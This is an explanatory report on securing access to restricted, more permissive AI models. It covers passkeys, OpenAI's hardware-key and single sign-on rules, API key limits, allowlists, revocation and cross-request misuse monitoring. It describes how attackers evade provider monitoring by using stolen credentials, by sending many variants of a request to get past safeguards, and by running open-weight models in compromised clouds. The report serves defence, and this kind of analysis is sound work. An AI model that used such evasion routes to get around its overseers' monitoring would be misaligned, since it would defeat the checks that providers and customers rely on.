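When someone types a password into a website, the site receives the secret itself, and so does a fake site. A passkey avoids this by using two linked cryptographic keys. The private key creates digital signatures, while the public key can check a signature but can't create one. W3C's *Web Authentication*, the web standard behind passkeys, defines the exchange between a website and an authenticator, which can be a phone, a laptop or a small device that plugs into a USB port. With a physical device it goes like this:

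1. Registration. The user logs in to an existing account and plugs in the device, which creates a pair of keys for that one website. The device keeps the private key and sends the public key to the site.
2. Challenge. At each later login, the site sends a new random value.
3. Address. The browser adds the address of the site that is asking.
4. Signature. The user touches the device, which signs the challenge and the address together. The private key never leaves it.
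5. Check. The site uses the public key to confirm that the signature matches this challenge and the site's own address.

Because each challenge is new, a thief can't reuse an old signature. Checking the address protects against fake login pages. Suppose a criminal sends a researcher to a copy of OpenAI's login page at a slightly different address. If the account used a password and a six-digit code, the researcher might type in both, and the criminal could enter them on the real site within seconds. With a passkey, the criminal's page can pass on a genuine challenge from OpenAI, but the browser reports the address it is really visiting. The device has no private key for that address, so it normally won't sign. Any signature it did produce would include the false address, and under W3C's rules the real site would reject it. A passkey is much more dependable than training people to be careful,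 because the researcher doesn't have to spot the misspelt address.

Phones and password managers can also store passkeys, and many copy them between a user's devices through the cloud. This is convenient, but someone who takes over the cloud account may get the passkeys too. For Daybreak, OpenAI wants at least one private key that stays on a single physical object.

OpenAI can't inspect the device, so it relies on attestation. During registration, the device sends signed information about its model, and OpenAI checks the signature. The check doesn't show who is holding the device. OpenAI accepts only models that have current certification under FIDO2, the industry standard for such devices, and that never export the private key. It currently rejects the TrustKey T110 and T120, although they appear to be certified.

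These requirements resemble the strictest of the three levels in the US government's authentication rules. At that level, NIST requires a phishing-resistant authenticator with a key that cannot be exported. At the middle level, a service only has to offer a phishing-resistant option, and users may decline it.

The weak point of passkeys is registration. An early version of the W3C standard describes a user who registers a passkey after signing in with an older method, possibly a password. A thief who already had that password could sign in and register their own device. OpenAI reduces this risk by signing the account out everywhere when a user enrols in its stricter login setting. It also checks the login setup before the identity check, so applicants secure their accounts before they show a passport.

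### What OpenAI requires of individuals

On April 30, 2026, OpenAI introduced Advanced Account Security, an optional setting for personal ChatGPT accounts that also covers Codex. From June 1, the company required it for individuals using its most permissive security models, though they could still use passkeys stored in software. On August 10, OpenAI announced that every individual Daybreak account would need a hardware key from September 1.

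Biometric Update reported that existing members needed a hardware key from September 1, but OpenAI's help pages from November say existing individual users had until October 1 to comply and keep their access. The later date looks like a one-month extension for people OpenAI had already approved. New applicants must meet the requirement before they can start the identity check. Someone without a suitable key can still use ChatGPT, but only with ordinary access.

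OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* describes a setting that requires a user to have two secure login methods, at least one of which works across devices. OpenAI then disables password logins and codes sent by text or email, shortens login sessions and emails the user about new logins.

Disabling the old login methods matters as much as adding the hardware key, because an account is only as secure as its weakest login method. According to OpenAI's instructions, someone who can't use a passkey on an ordinary account can select "Try another method". A criminal can select it too. A Daybreak user may keep a passkey in a password manager as the second method, which could bring back some of the weakness that the hardware key removes. OpenAI's setup includes a separate step for choosing which hardware keys to use with Daybreak, which suggests that the company has thought about this risk.

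A thief can get around a secure login by persuading customer support to reset it. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Introduces Advanced Account Security* (2026) notes that criminals commonly take over accounts by deceiving support workers. To prevent this, OpenAI doesn't let its staff reset the password, turn off Advanced Account Security, or add and remove login methods for an enrolled user.

Users who lose their devices have to use one of the recovery keys they saved during setup. Each key works only once, and the account stays locked for 48 hours after someone enters a valid one. This delay gives the owner time to notice if a thief has used a stolen key. Someone who loses every login method and every recovery key may lose the account permanently. That rule is harsh for an ordinary ChatGPT user, but easier to justify when the account gives access to a more permissive AI model for security work.

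OpenAI withdraws Daybreak access when an account stops meeting these requirements, so a thief can't weaken the account's login security and keep the access. To get it back, the user has to repeat the identity check and apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

The FIDO Alliance article on OpenAI's rule argues that hardware keys also make accounts more expensive to resell. Axios reports that OpenAI's users can buy a pair of keys for $68, or $34 each. Brokers in Indonesia paid about $3 to have a stranger open an ordinary Claude account. To transfer an account protected by a physical key, a broker would also have to buy the key and post it to the buyer. An intelligence service could easily afford this, but the expense would discourage someone who sells cheap accounts by the thousand. The seller could instead keep the key and send the buyer a live session, which would work until it expired.

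### What a passkey leaves exposed

A passkey protects the login, but much of the theft described so far bypasses the login. Programs that use an API key don't log in with a passkey, because nobody is there to touch the device each time a program sends a request. If a researcher accidentally publishes an API key, the passkey on their account won't stop a thief from using it.

A thief can also use a session that is already open. OpenAI warns in its general security advice that turning on a second login step doesn't end existing sessions, so a user who suspects an intruder should reset the password first. The user can also log out of all devices, which may take up to 30 minutes to work everywhere.

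An infected computer is a more serious problem because malicious software can copy the session or send requests from the same machine after a genuine login. Shorter sessions help against a thief who has copied the session to another computer, but they do little against one whose software is still on the infected machine and can wait for the next login.

A hardware key makes sharing an account less convenient, but it cannot stop a willing insider, such as the contractor in the Mythos Preview case.

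### The separate route for organisations

Advanced Account Security is available for personal accounts but not for accounts managed by a company. In April, OpenAI said that organisations in its trusted-access programme could instead declare that they used phishing-resistant authentication as part of single sign-on. With single sign-on, employees log in to their employer's identity system, which then confirms their identity to other services.

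By the end of November, OpenAI required organisations to enable and enforce single sign-on everywhere they use Daybreak Red. Enforcement matters because a secure company login gives little protection if employees can bypass it with a separate OpenAI password. Single sign-on also lets an employer cut off a departing employee in one place, though the employer has to revoke any API keys separately.

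Single sign-on is not phishing-resistant by itself. If the company's login accepts a password and a texted code, a thief can collect both with a fake page and then get into every service that trusts that login. This is why the April rule specified a particular kind of single sign-on. But a company's declaration is weaker evidence than attestation, which OpenAI's servers can check for each device.

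OpenAI therefore checks login devices more directly for individuals, who mostly have Blue access, than for organisations with the more powerful Red tier. There is a case for this, since a company has administrators, security staff and a contract with OpenAI, all of which an individual may lack. But the security of a Red account then depends heavily on how well the customer has set up its own systems.

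OpenAI requires individually approved Blue users to have a hardware key even if they belong to a ChatGPT Business workspace. If their account type prevents them from enrolling, they have to contact support.

### Restricting what a key can open

OpenAI ties each API key to a project, and an organisation can turn on Daybreak for only the projects that need it. A key can otherwise give more access than its owner intended. Truffle Security's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* describes Google keys that people had left in the public code of web pages, where anyone could copy them. Some also worked with Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Truffle Security found 2,863 live keys that were exposed this way and worked with Gemini in an archive of web pages collected in November 2025.

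The keys had become more valuable although nobody had changed them, so an owner who had correctly decided years ago that a web page's key was harmless had no obvious reason to check again. The Hacker News (2026) reported a Reddit user's claim that a stolen Google Cloud key had led to $82,314 in charges over two days, when the usual bill was $180 a month. It wasn't clear whether the thief had exploited this particular problem. Google said it had introduced measures to detect leaked keys and block their access to Gemini.

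Restricting a key works best if the restriction applies by default. OpenAI has moved in this direction with Daybreak. On some earlier models, a request from an approved project that didn't specify an access tier could get the highest one available. Since GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI has applied standard safeguards to these requests, so approved projects no longer get fewer refusals by accident.

### Shortening the time and limiting the place

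Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a copy. A key copied from an old backup may still work a year later, while a token that expires after an hour is probably useless by then. This helps only if the thief can't get another token. An intruder who controls the program that requests the tokens can keep getting new ones.

A network allowlist, which OpenAI requires by default for API access to GPT-6 Cyber, lets a copied key work only from approved networks. It protects well against misuse of a key that an employee publishes by mistake, even before the customer notices.

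An IP allowlist doesn't help once the thief is inside the approved network. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an intruder who ran an automated attack from a victim's cloud systems. The traffic came from the victim's addresses, so it looked legitimate. The attacker did not use a restricted model, but requests to one from the same machines could have passed an allowlist. A customer should therefore approve the few addresses used for security work rather than its whole office network.

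### Budgets, alerts and revocation

OpenAI advises customers to set alerts at several levels of a monthly budget, such as 90% and 95%. These are useful against a thief who runs up large charges, but they don't necessarily stop the spending. The thief can keep using the key until someone reads the email and deletes the key. A hard limit stops the spending automatically, but it may also cut off the customer's own service at a busy time.

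Budget alerts are much less useful if the thief asks only a few questions or tests keys with tiny requests, as one group in Google's November report did. Mandiant advises companies to watch for changes to AI accounts and services, according to Help Net Security, and these changes may reveal such thieves. An alert for these changes should almost never go off at a company that doesn't use AI at all. If someone switches on an AI service there, the company can investigate without first working out what normal use looks like.

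Providers can revoke some keys before a thief does much damage. When OpenAI finds one of its API keys on the public internet or inside a published app, it disables the key immediately. This may interrupt the customer's program, but leaving the key active would let anyone who found it use it. OpenAI can't find a key this way if someone copied it privately from a laptop.

Customers can revoke a stolen key faster if each program has its own key. OpenAI lets them track usage by key, so a company with separate keys for its chatbot, its website and its security tools can see which key a thief is using and delete only that one. If all three share a key, deleting it takes down all three, which gives employees a reason to delay.

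Revocation also has to cover what the thief has set up. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) recommends ending active sessions and replacing exposed credentials before removing the intruder's servers, because an intruder who still has access could rebuild everything. Changing a password leaves new servers, scheduled jobs and email-forwarding rules in place, so the customer has to look for these separately.

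The safeguards that remain for approved users apply to a thief using a stolen account, even if nobody has detected the theft. They protect least in the areas where the developer has relaxed them, which are the areas most useful to the thief.

In the table below, "stops" means the measure normally prevents the theft or makes the copy useless, "limits" means it reduces the damage, and "little" means a thief can usually ignore it.

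| Measure | Fake login page | Copied session | Copied API key | Stolen cloud administrator credential | Intruder on the customer's computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware passkey, with other logins disabled | Stops | Little | Little | Stops fake logins, but not copied keys | Little |
| Short-lived credentials | Little | Limits | Limits | Limits, unless the thief creates new ones | Little |
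| Keys restricted to one project | Little | Little | Limits | Little | Limits |
| Network allowlist | Stops, if it covers logins | Stops, if it covers sessions | Stops use from elsewhere | Little, if the thief can change the list | Little |
| Spending limit | Limits heavy use | Limits heavy use | Limits heavy use | Limits, if the thief cannot change it | Limits heavy use |
| Alerts on unusual activity | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
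| Revocation | Stops further use | Stops further use | Stops further use | Limits, until the customer removes new accounts | Limits, until the customer removes the intruder |
| Remaining safeguards | Limits harmful requests | Limits harmful requests | Limits harmful requests | Limits harmful requests | Limits harmful requests |

No measure in the table stops a thief in every case. An allowlist and a short-lived token work well together, because the allowlist limits where a copied credential works and the token's short life limits how long it works. When an intruder is on the customer's own computers, most of the measures only reduce the damage, and ordinary computer security matters more than anything the AI developer can offer.

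### What fast detection is worth

The largest theft in Google's November report, with more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, shows how much speed can matter. Taking those figures as exact gives a rate of 62,500 an hour. The damage depends on how long the key keeps working:

requests = hourly rate × (hours until someone notices + hours until the key stops working)

| Time until the key stops working | Requests | Share of 500,000 |
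|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | About 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 15 minutes | About 15,600 | 3% |
| 1 hour | 62,500 | 12.5% |
| 8 hours | 500,000 | 100% |

Cutting the thief off after 15 minutes would have prevented about 97% of the requests. If the victim's bill of nearly $1 million built up at a steady rate during those eight hours, a 15-minute theft would have cost about $31,000, which is still a large loss but one that many companies could survive.

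The two delays in the formula, detecting the theft and disabling the key, are separate problems. If software raises an alert after ten minutes but the only person who can delete the key is asleep for another two hours, the thief can send about 135,000 requests. Better detection could save at most ten minutes. Letting software suspend the key automatically would save far more time, but some of its alarms will be false and will cut off legitimate users. A company might accept automatic suspension for a key its security team uses a few hours a week, but not for the key behind its customer service.

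A monthly budget alert would have given an early warning here. On the same assumptions, the thief was spending about $2,100 a minute. A customer with an unspent budget of $10,000 and an alert set at 90% would have been warned in under five minutes, provided the usage figures were up to date.

Revoking a stolen key quickly helps much less when the thief wants only a few answers from a restricted model, because the thief keeps any answers already received. For this kind of theft, developers need controls that work before or during the request, such as an allowlist or a safeguard that recognises what the thief is asking for.

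### Monitoring and customers who want nothing kept

Providers can detect more misuse if they keep records of requests, but many businesses don't want them to, because the requests may contain confidential material such as a bank's client information or a law firm's privileged documents. Some of these customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't store prompts and answers after processing a request.

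A filter can still check each request as it arrives, but it can't compare today's request with last week's. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. She argues that the two together may suggest an attack that neither suggests alone.

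Stolen credentials are especially hard to detect from a single request, because the only evidence may be a change in the account's usual behavior. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* states that some of the misuse the company has seen involved stolen or misappropriated credentials belonging to business customers, and that these cases are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. Anthropic doesn't say there how often this happens.

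Anthropic responded by requiring 30-day retention of conversations with its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another reason besides theft. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a request in the hope that one will get past the safeguards, and this pattern is visible only when the versions are viewed together. By default, Anthropic's employees can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automatic system flags something, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records each access.

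Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and acknowledged that it could hurt the business, particularly if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI didn't, and in August it announced Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes this as a way to find patterns across requests without letting its employees see them. The records stay on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's with encryption keys that the customer controls. When the software finds a risk, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert, while the customer gets the full details. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that the technical details weren't public at launch, so outsiders couldn't verify the privacy claims.

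In September Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts, while Anthropic's software looks for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials. Alerts go directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. The company planned to phase the system in from the autumn. In the meantime, Anthropic's *Covered Models* lets eligible customers use the Fable models without retention, though filters still check every request as it arrives.

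The two companies have moved closer since August, when Axios described them as diverging. Both now accept that software should look for patterns over time and that the customer can hold the records. OpenAI gets a short signal about a problem and can use it to decide whether to act against the account. Anthropic, however, leaves the follow-up to the customer's staff, according to its announcement, although its automatic enforcement still applies.

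When a credential is stolen, the alert should go to the customer, whose staff can ask the employee whether they sent the requests. A developer would take much longer to do this. Alerting only the customer achieves nothing if the customer is misusing the model, or if the alert reaches the employee who is misusing it. A company using such a system should make sure that the people who receive alerts aren't the same people who use the restricted model.

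Storing records in the customer's cloud creates another risk, because a thief who has taken over that cloud account may be able to read or delete the records meant to reveal the theft. The customer can reduce this risk by keeping the records in a separate account with different administrators. This takes a little extra effort, and the companies that most need the protection may be the least likely to set it up.

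### Models beyond the provider's view

Developers can monitor attackers' requests only if they receive them. Google suspects that a China-linked group it calls UNC6508 avoids this monitoring by running open-weight models in its victims' clouds. The group has targeted academic, medical and military research organisations.

Protections for AI accounts would have made little difference here, because the group could download the model freely and needed access only to computers. Ticong notes that detection in such a case depends more on the victim's own cloud security. One more busy server may not stand out at a research organisation, which already uses a lot of computing power. She recommends tracing any unexpected processor use to an approved project and a named person.

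Google found in earlier investigations that the group had stayed in some research networks for more than a year and, in one case, had used an administrator's account to forward selected emails to itself. An alert on sudden spending would be poorly suited to catching an intruder this patient, who has good reason to keep the computing load low.

This limits what restricted access can achieve, but restricting access still helps because an attacker who avoids monitoring this way has to use a weaker model for now. Better monitoring of hosted models may push more attackers to do this, so a developer that sees less misuse on its own service shouldn't assume that misuse has fallen overall.

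### Who is responsible

OpenAI rightly describes account security as a shared responsibility, but sharing it can leave each party expecting another to act. When a company uses an OpenAI model through Amazon, for example, OpenAI decides whether to approve the company, Amazon checks its cloud credentials, and the company decides which employees and programs may use those credentials. If a thief uses them, the activity may look normal to all three.

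| Party | What it controls | What it can see best | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Approval, restricted models and the main safeguards | Patterns of misuse across many customers | Whether an employee has left, or which jobs are authorised |
| Cloud provider | Cloud logins, available services and quotas | New accounts, servers and changes to services | Why the customer made a change |
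| Customer | Staff, projects, keys, budgets and approved networks | Who should be working, and on what | The same attacker's activity at other companies |

The customer has the most work to do, often with the least expertise. It has to store keys safely, set alerts, remove access for people who leave and respond to incidents at night. OpenAI warns that the account owner may also have to pay the charges after an account takeover. A provider that bills its customer for stolen use loses less from the theft than the customer does, so it has less incentive to prevent theft. This is a good argument for making providers responsible for the default settings. A large provider can give every new key limited permissions and a short life by default, while thousands of customers would each have to find and change the setting.

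Some responsibilities can't be shifted from one party to another because each party has information the others lack. Whoever learns something first therefore has to tell the others. For example, a developer won't know that a contractor finished work on Friday unless the customer or vendor reports it. If a thief is using keys from 30 companies, only the developer or the cloud provider is likely to notice, since a customer can't see activity on other companies' keys.

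Most documented duties to report come from contracts and advice. OpenAI asks customers to report a suspected compromise as soon as possible. Anthropic promises to notify organisations of breaches of the data it retains, in line with its agreements with them. This covers a failure on Anthropic's side, but may not cover a customer losing its own key. US law does require developers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI keeps flagged images for this purpose even for customers with zero data retention.

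A developer's legal duty to report a stolen credential to the authorities depends on how the law defines an incident. A rule about stolen model weights wouldn't cover it, because the thief uses the model without having a copy. A rule about unauthorised access to a model could, but if it applied to every leaked API key, regulators would receive many reports of ordinary billing fraud. A more useful rule would require a report when someone gains unapproved use of a restricted model, whether through a stolen key, a shared login or a contractor's account that has too much access. Such events should be rare enough to investigate individually.
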